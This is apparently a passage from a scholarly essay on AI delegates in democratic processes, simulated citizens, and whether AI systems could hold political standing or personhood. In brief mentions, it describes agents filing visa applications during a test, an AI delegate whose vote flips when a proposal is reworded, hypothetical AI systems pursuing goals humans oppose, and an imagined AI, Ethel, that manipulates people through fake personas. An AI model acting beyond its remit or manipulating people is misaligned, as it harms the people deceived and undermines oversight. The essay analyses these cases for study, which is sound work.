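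Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from 2,290 people in Britain who took part in 1,662 small-group exercises. In each exercise, three to five people wrote their opinions on a contested question, an AI mediator drafted a common statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models on data from 1,828 of the participants, then had them write only the criticisms for the other 462. One participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model made the same point, while the smaller one agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

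When trained models replaced one or all members of a group, the expected approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. Untrained models did significantly worse. Both trained models were very small by current standards, so today's models should do better. However, the approval scores were another model's predictions rather than the participants' own judgments.

The definition also lets an agent pass the test because its user would have had little influence anyway. The mediator tended to disregard criticisms that were out of line with the rest, so replacing one person made little difference whichever model did it. The problem is worse in large votes. In a referendum with a million voters, an agent that tossed a coin for its user would almost never change the result. Jarrett and colleagues don't propose to use their agents this way. They say that the training is for simulation and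 that they are not advocating substitutes for human accountability.

### Simulated publics

An agent that knows little about its user has to guess the user's views, and models do this badly. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave a model 640 Korean personas and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. The personas' answers differed from those of the matching demographic groups in the surveys by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group to be more supportive than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference 49 times, which is about chance.

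Jang and colleagues then tried to reproduce a real deliberation, in which a South Korean panel considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panellists who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the material and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers used each of six models to build 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. The agents debated in groups of six, and under every model a majority ended up favouring a halt to construction.

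In a separate experiment, the agents exchanged reasons politely and often changed sides, but for five of the six models their final positions were nearly the same whether or not they could see each other's arguments. So a convincing transcript is poor evidence that the arguments persuaded any of the participants.

Telling each Shin-Kori agent its respondent's actual answer did bring the results closer to the real panel's, mostly because the agents then took the side they were told to take. This supports Habermolt's use of an interview and counts against letting agents speak on subjects the interview didn't cover. Jang and colleagues oppose using simulated participants in place of the public in policy decisions, though they think simulated debates may help bring out arguments.

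Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, would bar officials from relying on simulations of people who did not help design and check them, and from treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. They also want a named party to answer for each choice in the process. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by simulating lawmakers from their public records, which anyone can check the simulations against. The machinist has no such record. Unlike a simulated citizen, he has consented to his agent, but the agent is also simulating him once it comments on something he has never mentioned.

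### Unequal delegates

People who try delegation seem to like it reasonably well. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people in the United States to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, they argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In the second, an agent interviewed them and argued for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they argued for themselves, 6.9 when the agent argued for them and 6.1 when the single system wrote the policy.

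Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking for oneself, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches their satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ten-point ratings the agents closed only a little over half the gap. Participants who spoke for themselves were also talking to software. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

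One result is awkward for Enríquez and colleagues. Participants who sent an agent changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for those who spoke themselves. The difference is statistically significant but small, so people who delegate still change their opinions. The figures don't measure whether the new opinions were better considered.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 debates among agents representing simulated people, to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the group's budget came to the one the agent's person wanted. The similarity score is 100 minus half the total difference between the two budgets. If the person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the total difference is 20 and the score is 90.

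Agents got closer to their person's budget if that person had told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state figures. Speaking later also helped. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than the rest, and those running on Mistral's models had less. Giving everyone an agent therefore wouldn't give everyone an equal say. People differ in how well they argue too, but they can't usually pay to become more persuasive or simply turn off their own politeness. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Limiting how often each agent may speak might help, though Anthis and colleagues haven't tested this. They recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

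Whoever words a proposal can also influence an agent's vote. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist describes building a delegate and giving it a deliberately hard shareholder proposal. It recommended the vote its owner would have cast, for the owner's reasons, but changes to the proposal's text made it recommend the opposite. Its owner won't let it vote unsupervised and expects campaigns to start writing ballot measures for the AI delegates that will read them.

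### May a delegate's opinion enter a tally?

An official can weigh a delegate's argument like any other, but counting the argument as the user's opinion is harder to justify. If the Labor Department received 10,000 delegated opinions against its fee proposal, it would learn that 10,000 people had agents and that those agents inferred their users were opposed. On Habermolt's evidence, some of that inferred opposition would come from the model rather than the users.

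*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people who cast a ballot decide for themselves how their preference becomes a number. When an AI system turns their words into a number, they can't readily inspect how it does so, so it is doubtful that they have given informed consent to the result. An agent that casts a yes or no vote raises the same problem, because the user can't readily inspect how it gets from its memory of them to that vote.

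Better consent would help. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that act inside people's online accounts, calls for authorisation that is explicit, specific to a task and revocable, with a log of what the agent did and a further confirmation for risky actions. "Speak up about my savings" falls well short of this standard. "Tell the Labor Department that I oppose putting fees in footnotes" would meet it, and the department could fairly count it. But the machinist would then have formed the opinion himself, and the agent would again be only a tool for delivering it.

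*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers the idea for shareholder votes, which are an easier case than elections. Shareholders already vote by proxy, and their votes depend on how many shares they own, so they don't need equal voting power. In elections, Britain lets a voter appoint a proxy but limits how many people one proxy may vote for. A single company's model voting for millions would defeat the purpose of that limit, even if it were designed to follow each voter's wishes.

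Review is most useful before the agent files anything. If people behaved as they did on Habermolt, a rule that counts every opinion unless the user objects would treat silence as agreement more than nine times out of ten. A rule that counts only opinions the user has confirmed would produce a smaller but meaningful total. Caputo's modest version fits this rule well, since the agent finds the proposal, explains it in a paragraph and asks the machinist whether he is for or against it.

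The right to recall an agent is a limited safeguard because recall doesn't always undo what the agent has done. It works on Habermolt because debates stay open and the platform recomputes the result after every edit. But a machinist who reads his confirmation email after a federal comment period closes can dismiss his agent and still may not be able to withdraw what it filed. Elected representatives aren't a good precedent. Removing one doesn't undo the votes already cast, but voters accept this because those votes were the representative's own.

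An agency could hear from delegates without being misled if it published their opinions separately and reported how many their users had confirmed. A binding vote makes no such separation, so an unconfirmed opinion would count as much as one the voter had thought about.

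## Could an AI agent be a member or a denizen?

An agent that votes on the machinist's behalf uses his vote. Some philosophers and political theorists have asked whether an AI system could have a vote of its own, or at least a smaller share in politics that didn't come from a user. Almost none of them thinks today's agents qualify. But their answers depend on what gives anyone a right to vote, and democratic theorists have never agreed on that.

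The demos is the set of people or entities with a right to take part in governing a democracy. A democracy can't decide who belongs to its demos by voting alone, because somebody first has to decide who votes. In 1959 Swiss men voted against letting Swiss women vote in federal elections, and in 1971 they voted for it. The 1959 result was a proper majority decision by the electorate at the time, but few people now would call it democratic.

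One view is that history or shared identity fixes the demos, and that democracy concerns only what happens inside it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, points out that on this view a community where one person in a thousand can vote is no less democratic than one where every adult can. The campaigns to give the vote to women, workers and Indigenous people would then have had nothing to do with democracy. Goodin thinks these implications refute the view, and looks for a principle for deciding who ought to be included.

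### Affected by a decision, or bound by it

The all-affected principle would give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, links it to the Roman legal maxim that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval, and to the ordinary wish to "have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life". The principle is appealing in cases of cross-border pollution. In the 1970s and 1980s, sulphur from British coal-fired power stations drifted to Scandinavia and helped make many lakes too acid for fish. Norwegian anglers had no vote in Britain, but the principle implies that they should have had some say over the emissions.

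Goodin, who defended the principle at length in 2007, thinks it goes much further. Whether a British decision affects the anglers depends on what Britain decides. If Britain fits filters and the lakes recover, the decision has done the anglers no harm, and one could argue that they never had a claim to take part in it. To avoid this circularity, Goodin extends the principle to everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect, which is nearly everybody alive. Goodin accepts this result and describes the ideal as one worldwide electorate, but grants that it may be politically impossible and perhaps undesirable, given how little sympathy people have for distant strangers.

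The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone a decision binds. The anglers have no claim under it, because British law doesn't bind people in Norway. A Turkish nurse who has worked in Berlin for twenty years has a strong claim. She pays German taxes and must follow German tenancy law, but she can't vote for the parliament that sets them unless she becomes a citizen.

Theorists disagree about what it takes to be bound by the law. Some say the law binds the people whom the state may coerce. But how much pressure a threat of force puts on someone depends on how the law affects them, so this view tends to become a version of the all-affected principle. Others say the law binds whoever has a legal duty to obey it.

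### What would let a machine in

Neither principle mentions human beings. Theorists who apply them to AI start by asking which properties matter, regardless of species. On a loose reading, both principles would admit existing software.

The all-affected principle is the first test of membership. In a thin sense, anything organised around a goal has an interest in reaching it, as a tree has an interest in water. Philosophers call these teleo interests. If the Labor Department closed its comment form to software, the machinist's agent would fail at its task, so the decision would affect its teleo interests and the agent would belong in the demos. By the same reasoning, a virus would belong in the demos whenever a ministry ordered vaccines.

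Goodin argues that including people with no stake in a proposal does no harm, since people who vote on their interests will vote at random when they have none at stake, and random votes cancel out. Truly random votes do nearly cancel. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the gap between their yes and no votes would typically be about a thousand, too small to overturn a majority of 10,000 among everyone else. But if 51% of the million vote against that majority, the gap is 20,000 and they reverse the result.

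Goodin concedes that the argument fails if the extra votes aren't random, and mentions expatriates as a possible case. Agents' votes would probably be much less random than expatriates', given how alike agents' opinions on Habermolt were.

Government regulation of AI does not by itself make AI agents subject to the law, as the all-subjected principle requires, because regulation of a thing usually binds the people who make or use it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts duties on companies and other bodies that provide or use AI systems, not on the systems themselves. An agent would have duties of its own only if the law treated it as a legal person.

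Legal personhood is the first of several conditions that theorists add, and it is the easiest to meet, since a legislature can declare almost anything a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a form of "electronic personality" for the most sophisticated robots, and Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot, Sophia, a citizen. Some legal scholars think software could meet the condition without any new law by taking control of a company. American legislators have mostly gone the other way. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, count a dozen states that have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.

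Legal personality is a poor test of who ought to belong to the demos, because it would let a legislature admit an AI agent by granting that status and expel it by withdrawing the status. American slave codes denied enslaved people most of the rights of legal persons, which was an injustice to them and did not defeat their claim to vote.

A stricter version also requires the ability to comply with the law. This excludes rivers, which can't obey a statute, but software is harder to classify. In 2017 Henry Prakken, who studies law and AI, examined whether self-driving cars could obey Dutch traffic law and found that vague and conflicting rules made this difficult. AI agents have since become much better at interpreting vague rules. They still do things like filing visa applications during a test, but the condition requires only the ability to comply, and people also break the law and keep their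 votes.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the evidence is already strong that language models can analyse moral questions, but they call the models "deeply inconstant" and say that nobody yet knows how to turn this understanding into wise action. An agent that can explain a rule one day and ignores it the next has the ability in some sense, but probably not in a sense that a fellow citizen would want to rely on.

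The strictest version, which draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, requires the ability to recognise legitimate authority. People stay back from a cliff edge because falling would kill them, but many obey the law partly because it is the law. Raz held that every legal system claims to give people this second kind of reason. On this version, only someone who can judge whether that claim is justified is fully subject to the law. An agent trained to follow statutes could comply perfectly without ever making that judgement.

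A current model can write a sensible essay on whether a military junta's decrees bind anyone. But sceptics say that functioning like a moral agent doesn't make a system one. If they are right, no essay can show that the model is a moral agent.

### Which interests count

The all-affected principle needs a different kind of condition to exclude the tree and the virus. Theorists usually count only psychological interests, those that come from having a mind, but they disagree about how much of a mind an entity needs for its interests to count.

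One proposed test is autonomy, the capacity to form, pursue and revise a plan for one's life. It fits existing electorates fairly well because it leaves out children, nearly all animals, and tourists, whose life plans are hardly affected by the budget of a town they visit. It would exclude today's AI agents and admit a future AI that could set and revise its own aims. But the test is supposed to identify whose interests deserve political concern, and it wrongly implies that a baby's interests don't count at all.

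The other proposal is consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. Babies and many animals have it, but current AI systems probably don't, although experts dispute both the tests for consciousness and the theory behind them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) finds it unclear whether AI yet has any of the probable indicators of personhood. Under this proposal, whether to include an AI depends on whether anyone can establish that it is conscious, which may take a very long time.

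Two imaginary machines show what each principle leaves out. One can feel distress but does not understand what a tax is. The consciousness version of the all-affected principle would include it in the demos, though it could not take part in politics. The other follows every law and can judge whether a government deserves obedience, but nothing is good or bad for it. The strictest version of the all-subjected principle would admit it once a legislature made it a legal person, though it is hard to see what its vote would protect.

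The natural fix is to require both consciousness and the capacity for political action, and the purpose of each principle supports this. Defenders of the all-affected principle usually want those affected to have control over decisions, which only an agent can exercise. Defenders of the all-subjected principle want to protect freedom, which matters only to a being with interests.

The table gives the answer under each condition, with a six-year-old child for comparison. The rows on complying with the law and judging its authority assume that a legislature has already made the machine a legal person.

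| Condition for belonging | Six-year-old child | Today's AI agents | Machine that feels but can't act politically | Capable machine with no welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected, with any interest at all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affected, and able to plan a life | Not yet | No | No | Yes |
| Affected, and conscious | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Bound, as a legal person | Yes | If a legislature says so | If a legislature says so | If a legislature says so |
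| Bound, and able to comply | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Bound, and able to judge authority | Not yet | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Conscious and able to act politically | Not yet | No | No | No |

A child who fails the combined test can still be represented. Goodin says that when people can't vote for themselves, someone else should speak for their interests, as guardians do for underage heirs. A good guardian has to know what the other party needs and care enough to act on it, which is why the job usually goes to family or friends. The machine that feels distress would be owed a guardian of this kind, but it isn't obvious who would qualify. The company that built it knows the most about it but also makes money from its work.

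### The dispute over the capable machine

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the combined test. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that two "moral powers" make someone a full and equal member of society: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, roughly the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing. They argue that neither requires feeling anything, so an AI with both powers would be a person with valid claims on the state, even if it had no inner life.

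One of their reasons is that nobody can prove that anyone is conscious, including themselves. A state that demanded such proof would set a test no newcomer could pass, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that societies have often excluded people for supposedly lacking some inner capacity that they plainly displayed. Their other reason is liberal restraint. A liberal state doesn't ask how strongly its citizens feel about their income or rights before granting them, so it shouldn't ask whether a candidate for citizenship feels anything.

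Sunstein (2026), in *Does AI Have Rights?*, takes almost the opposite view, that a being has rights if and only if it has the capacity for emotions such as joy and distress. On this view, an AI without that capacity has no moral claim that a government could violate.

The disagreement is about whether you can wrong someone who can't feel any harm done to them. Some human cases suggest that you can. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, even though the friend will never know. But the friend had a life in which the promise mattered, and the capable machine has never had such a life. Sunstein's side seems to me to have the stronger argument about voting in particular, because one purpose of voting is to protect people from governments that would otherwise ignore what happens to them. Anyone who thinks the point of a vote is equal respect for reasoning agents will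 probably disagree.

Consciousness is a difficult condition for a state to apply, though. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) predicts that some people will form emotional bonds with AI systems and conclude that they are conscious, while others will find the idea absurd. It proposes managing such a dispute mainly through continuing public deliberation. If consciousness were a condition of membership, the existing members would be deliberating about who belongs in the demos.

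Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't want AI persons to join on human terms. They doubt that "one person, one vote" would make sense for software that can copy itself, and suggest that humans and artificial persons might even need separate constitutions. They also don't think current systems have the two powers, and they expect future systems to have them only if developers build them in on purpose. The first decision, on their account, is whether to create such persons at all.

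### Settled foreigners

States have long given settled foreigners a status between having a vote and having no rights at all. In 1990 the Swedish political scientist Tomas Hammar revived an old English legal word, denizen, for such people. They had secure residence, the right to work and most social benefits. The main right they lacked was a vote in national elections.

Some of them could vote in local elections. Sweden has let foreigners vote in municipal elections since 1976, originally after three years' residence, and several of its neighbours followed. Citizens of one European Union country who live in another can vote in its local elections. Takoma Park, a small city in Maryland, has let non-citizens vote for its council since the early 1990s, and in 2016 San Francisco's voters decided to let non-citizen parents vote in school board elections.

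Courts have blocked other attempts. In 1990 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a Schleswig-Holstein law that let some foreigners vote in local elections, because the court read the constitution as giving public power to the German people. In 2025 New York State's highest court struck down a similar New York City law that would have covered roughly 800,000 people.

These laws are the best precedent for dividing political standing into parts. A place can give someone a say over bus fares but not over war, and it can make that say depend on how long they have lived there or whether they have a child in school. But the disputes over these laws were about who belonged. Nobody in Kiel doubted that the council could make a Danish welder's life better or worse. For an AI agent, the main doubt is whether it can be better or worse off, so the precedent would help an agent only after someone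 had established that it has a stake.

The political theorist Rainer Bauböck usefully sorts these claims into three kinds. People whose interests a decision affects can claim a hearing. People a government rules can claim its protection and a right to contest its actions. Citizenship is for stakeholders, meaning people whose freedom or well-being is tied to the community's future. So the Norwegian angler gets a hearing in Britain, while the nurse in Berlin gets protection at once and, after twenty years, has a strong claim to citizenship.

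Bauböck holds that a being has the relevant kind of interests only if it is sentient, has a sense of self and can act on purposes. An agent that could only act on purposes would not qualify in its own right for any of his three forms of democratic inclusion.

### Pigeons, dogs and software

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka extended this scheme to animals in their 2011 book *Zoopolis*. They argue that an animal's political standing, like a person's, should depend on its relationship to human societies. Wild animals form something like sovereign communities, whose territory humans should leave alone. Pigeons, squirrels and other animals that live among people without belonging to anyone are denizens. They should have secure residence and some accommodation, for example in the design of buildings and roads, but people don't need to train them or bring them into a shared way of life.

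Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens because humans bred them into dependence and brought them into society, and so owe them membership. A dog can't vote or read a manifesto, but it shows what it wants to people who know it well, and those people can represent it. Many critics find it a stretch to call this citizenship.

If AI agents had welfare, anyone who accepted the reasoning in *Zoopolis* would find it hard to grant them only denizenship. Readers who want a modest status for agents tend to favor that category because it places fewer demands on both sides. But agents aren't like pigeons, which arrived uninvited and live without human help. Companies make agents for human purposes, train them to cooperate and can switch them off. In origin and dependence, agents are more like dogs and cattle, the group with the strongest claim to membership.

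But *Zoopolis* makes an argument about beings that can suffer. Dependence creates obligations to a dog because neglect hurts it, which isn't true of a spreadsheet that depends on its user.

The other grounds for denizenship carry over even less well. A three-year residence rule assumes that the resident will still be there after three years. The machinist's agent might run on a server in Oregon this morning and one in Ireland tonight with no change to its work, and he could delete it next week and start another with the same notes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably have experiences, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person, because people exercise Rawls's moral powers over a whole life.

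Vulnerability is a mixed case. An agent can't go hungry, and its owner can restore it from a backup after almost any accident. But its developer can rewrite its aims, which no government can do to a foreigner. If an agent were capable of being harmed, this would be a more serious vulnerability than any human denizens face.

Suppose a legislature nevertheless gave agents a denizen's status, with protection and consultation but no vote. Protection would mean rules on how people may treat them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the question of whether some AI systems that aren't persons should have legal protections, as animals do. A rule against needlessly running a system in states that resemble pain might be easy to follow, but a rule against deleting agents would be absurd if it covered the thousands of copies that an ordinary office starts and stops in a day.

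Consultation would mean asking agents about decisions that concern them. Anthropic took a small private step of this sort in November 2025, when it promised to interview its models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about future models. A regulator could ask the same questions before writing a rule on retirement. The answers would be hard to interpret because Anthropic trained the models, and an official couldn't easily tell a preference from a habit of speech. Bauböck's sorting gives a hearing to those whose interests a decision affects. A denizen agent might therefore properly be heard on its own shutdown, but it has no stake in pension fees and could speak about the machinist's savings only on his behalf.

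Denizenship has also been bad for some people. Michael Walzer argued in the 1980s that a state that keeps guest workers permanently without a path to citizenship rules them like a tyrant. Unlike a pigeon, an AI with the abilities of an adult human might mind being a denizen a great deal.

### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine such an AI. Emma is a whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces the causal structure of a brain. A company called OpenMind builds her around 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She thinks at least as well as an ordinary adult, and the science of the time strongly suggests that she is conscious. She meets nearly every condition in the table. Yet she can't vote, own property or freely sign a contract, and OpenMind doesn't let her form political opinions because it doesn't want her to annoy any customers.

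Bradley and Saad argue that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents with abilities like hers have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them, and she has none. Disenfranchisement is one of ten wrongs they think a company could easily commit while making such a system safe, along with deception, confinement and destroying unwanted versions.

The argument is persuasive for Emma because her designers copied her from people. If the nurse in Berlin has an interest in having a say, it is hard to explain why a working copy of a human mind doesn't. Bradley and Saad also apply their concerns to advanced successors of today's language models. The inference is much weaker for these systems, because a language model can learn to talk like a disenfranchised citizen from what disenfranchised citizens wrote.

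OpenMind could try to make Emma content without a vote. Bradley and Saad discuss a similar case from Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in which designers give a conscious space probe a joyful desire to dive into the sun. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma's values come from years of manipulation, so her contentment wouldn't excuse the process that produced it, and that she should have the chance to reflect on her values and change them. The company also couldn't make up for the wrong by giving her pleasures. Schwitzgebel observes that someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't justify it by having once supported her pay rise.

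A more serious reply is that human safety justifies the exclusion. Bradley and Saad answer that the perpetrators of many atrocities defended them as protecting their own group, so the standard for this justification should be extremely high. They don't rule out meeting it, and an electorate facing millions of minds whose aims it couldn't verify would have a better reason for exclusion than most groups have had.

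When Emma starts to think it wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. If she could vote while this went on, OpenMind would in effect control her vote. Before giving her the vote, a state would have to stop the company from editing her opinions, but this editing is also how the company keeps her safe. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay making such systems until they have dealt with these problems. That seems wiser than making Emma first and then arguing about whether she can vote.

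Most real cases will probably be less clear than Emma's. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), Schwitzgebel describes AI systems that could reasonably be considered persons but could also reasonably be considered far short of personhood. Denying them full rights risks gravely wronging them, but granting those rights risks sacrificing real human interests for systems that have no interests worth the sacrifice. In a later essay, *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel supposes that some group of systems has a 15% chance of being conscious, rights-deserving persons. Treating them as full equals would mean giving them a path to citizenship and the vote.

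If each system had 15% of a vote, to match the odds that it is a person, twenty million of them would cast the equivalent of three million votes. But if the systems are all of one kind, either all of them are persons or none is, so the uncertainty doesn't average out across them. There would be an 85% chance that none of those votes came from a person. A hearing for the systems' interests is easier to scale to the odds, because officials can give a doubtful interest some weight without letting it decide anything.

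### Rights for reasons of convenience

Su and Teo's four routes to rights avoid the question of what an agent is, but they give weaker support for political standing than for other rights.

- **Agency law.** If this law covered software, the machinist's comment would still be his, and his agent would have gained no claim of its own.
- **Embeddedness.** The law can trace what agents do by requiring registration and records, without granting rights. Chesterman (2026) argues that existing legal frameworks can deal with the near-term gaps in accountability, and that only the eventual development of superintelligence might force a deeper change.
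- **Coordination.** An agent's usefulness to a large group is a good reason to let it into the room. The clerk of a parliament may speak, advise and read every document, and has no vote because the job doesn't need one.
- **A counterweight to companies.** An agent with a right to report illegal orders to a regulator might check the firm that runs it. An agent with a vote would add to the firm's power for as long as the firm controlled its training.

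The objection that legal duties alone would be enough has a precedent in how the law treats objects. In admiralty law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, but this doesn't give the ship a right to be heard. A defender could reply that a capable agent, unlike a ship, may have information about what happened, so a court or agency would do well to hear its side. This is sensible, but it makes the agent something like a witness, who has no claim to help decide the case.

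Sunstein accepts that governments might grant legal rights to emotionless software because doing so is useful. These rights would have a different basis from the nurse's, so a legislature could repeal them without wronging the agent if they stopped being useful.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect companies to build human-level AI systems that pursue goals humans don't want. This would put humans and AI systems in strategic competition, which could lead to violence. They propose giving such systems private-law rights, including rights to make contracts and own property, so that the systems would have something to gain from peaceful dealings and something to lose from breaking them off.

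Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AI systems property rights counts against giving them the vote. Its premise is that the systems want things that humans don't. On that premise, trading with them is much safer than letting them write the law, because a contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, while a vote helps to make rules for everyone. The case therefore doesn't show that a vote would calm the conflict further, even though extending the franchise arguably had that effect in nineteenth-century Europe.

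Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for many reasons, especially to solve practical problems. They argue that a society can separate these rights and responsibilities. A legislature could let an agent hold a fund from which it pays fines, or require a government agency to acknowledge the agent's filings, without settling whether the agent is conscious.

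The right to be counted would be a poor choice to include in AI agents' bundle of rights, because counting an agent that wants nothing for itself would only make the tally wrong.

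## The argument from corporations

Companies already have a bundle of rights of the kind that Leibo and colleagues describe, which includes political speech but not a vote. Supporters of political rights for AI agents can therefore argue that being artificial does not by itself disqualify an agent.

This seems right, but it removes only one objection. Whether agents should have the same rights depends on why companies have them. The Supreme Court has given two reasons, which lead to different answers for some agents.

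### How companies got political speech

In 1976 Massachusetts voters were about to decide whether their legislature could tax individual incomes at graduated rates. Two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to pay for advertisements against the proposal. A state criminal law forbade companies to spend money on a ballot question unless it materially affected their business, and specified that a question solely about taxing individuals never did. A company that broke this law could be fined $50,000, and its officers could be imprisoned for a year.

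The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the law, reasoning that a company's right to speak comes from its right to protect its property, so a company may speak only when its property or business is at stake. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Justice Lewis Powell thought the state court should have asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment exists to protect, rather than whether companies have the same First Amendment rights as people. He held that an advertisement about a tax referendum plainly was such speech, and that its value in informing voters didn't depend on who had paid for it.

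Massachusetts also argued that corporate money would drown out individual citizens. Powell answered that nobody had shown corporate advertising to be overwhelming, or even significant, in the state's referendums. The state's other argument was that the law protected shareholders who disagreed with the managers. The Federal Election Commission's summary, *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, notes that the law did this badly, because it let a company lobby legislators against its shareholders' wishes but forbade it to spend money on a referendum even if every shareholder agreed.

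Powell left elections for public office aside, since a company that helps a candidate win may expect something in return. The Court took up such elections in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). The Chamber wanted to buy a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate, which was a felony in Michigan if the money came from its general funds. The Court upheld the ban. It worried about large fortunes that companies build with legal advantages such as limited liability, and that have little to do with how many people share the companies' politics.

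Twenty years later, the Court overruled *Austin* in *Citizens United v. FEC* (Justia). Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it through video on demand during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from using their general funds for such broadcasts in the 30 days before a primary. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, held that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation. Kennedy argued that all speakers pay for their speech with money they earned in the market, and that *Austin*'s reasoning would allow Congress to silence newspapers, since companies own most of them.

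The Citizens United ruling covers spending that a company doesn't coordinate with a candidate. It left in place the ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make sponsors identify themselves.

### Members and audiences

A 2003 decision that Justice John Paul Stevens quoted in dissent gives both reasons for protecting corporate speech, holding that companies' interests in speaking are "derived largely from those of their members and of the public".

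One reason to protect corporate speech is that people don't lose the right to speak when they join together, so a company speaks for the citizens associated in it. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on this in *Citizens United*, arguing that nobody would let Congress censor the Republican or Democratic Party on the ground that a party isn't an individual American. The other reason is that voters benefit from hearing facts and arguments from many sources, whoever the speaker is.

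A small club whose members vote on every press release satisfies both rationales. A large listed company satisfies the association rationale much less well. Its shareholders may vote for different parties, and some own shares through a pension fund without knowing that they do. *Citizens United and the Paradox of "Corporate Speech"* argues that none of the justices adequately explained the idea of corporate speech, which it traces to the law on freedom of association. Its subtitle describes a move from "freedom of association" to "freedom of the association". This distinction matters for software because an agent can be an entity without being an association.

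Both sides can cite Scalia's opinion. He wrote that the First Amendment protects "speech", not speakers, and Character.AI's lawyers later echoed the phrase in defending the company's chatbot. But he also wrote that the Bill of Rights sets out the rights of men and women, "not, for example, of trees or polar bears", and that the power to publish thoughts "belongs only to human beings". In his account, a company could have free speech because its spokesman is a human being who speaks for the human beings behind it.

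### Three agents

Suppose a trucking company owns an agent that files comments against an emissions rule. If managers set the company's position, the association rationale is equally strong for the agent and for a human lobbyist. The audience rationale applies too, because the company knows what new engines would cost it. The agent needs no rights of its own, since the comments are the company's. Scalia's remark about human spokesmen, read literally, might exclude a comment that no employee saw, but a court would probably accept that a manager had authorised it.

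The machinist's agent serves only one person, but that doesn't by itself defeat the analogy, since *Citizens United* also covers corporations with a single shareholder. But the analogy gives the machinist no right he lacked, because he already has a citizen's full right to speak. A company also has a charter, officers and usually a board to settle what counts as its position, while he and his agent can settle what he thinks about footnotes only by his reading the draft.

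The association rationale is hardest to apply to an agent that no living person runs. For example, a beekeeper in Vermont might set up an agent to campaign against a pesticide, pay for ten years of computing in advance, and die. The agent would go on posting articles and writing to legislators. Foundations also carry out the wishes of dead founders, but living trustees run them and can change course. If Vermont switched off the beekeeper's agent, it would not interfere with anyone's freedom to associate.

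The audience rationale holds up fairly well in this case. A farmer might learn something from the articles, and a law that silenced only agents opposed to pesticides would be censorship. But the right belongs to the farmer, as it belonged to the academics in the case of the Belgian Marxist, and it gives the agent no political standing of its own. The right is also compatible with disclosure. The sponsorship rules in *Citizens United* were meant partly to let voters weigh a message by its source, so Vermont could presumably require the agent's posts to state that no living person directs them.

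### When software does the company's thinking

The association rationale assumes that people run companies. *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech* (2023), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professor Michael Siebecker, summarises a 2022 article arguing that this assumption is failing. Siebecker imagines a gun maker, Fun Guns, that hires a consulting firm to revive its sales. The consultants' AI system, Ethel, finds that people buy more guns when they fear the government, distrust the media and hold racist or nationalist views. So Ethel profiles potential customers and creates fake people online who befriend them and push them towards those views, without ever mentioning guns.

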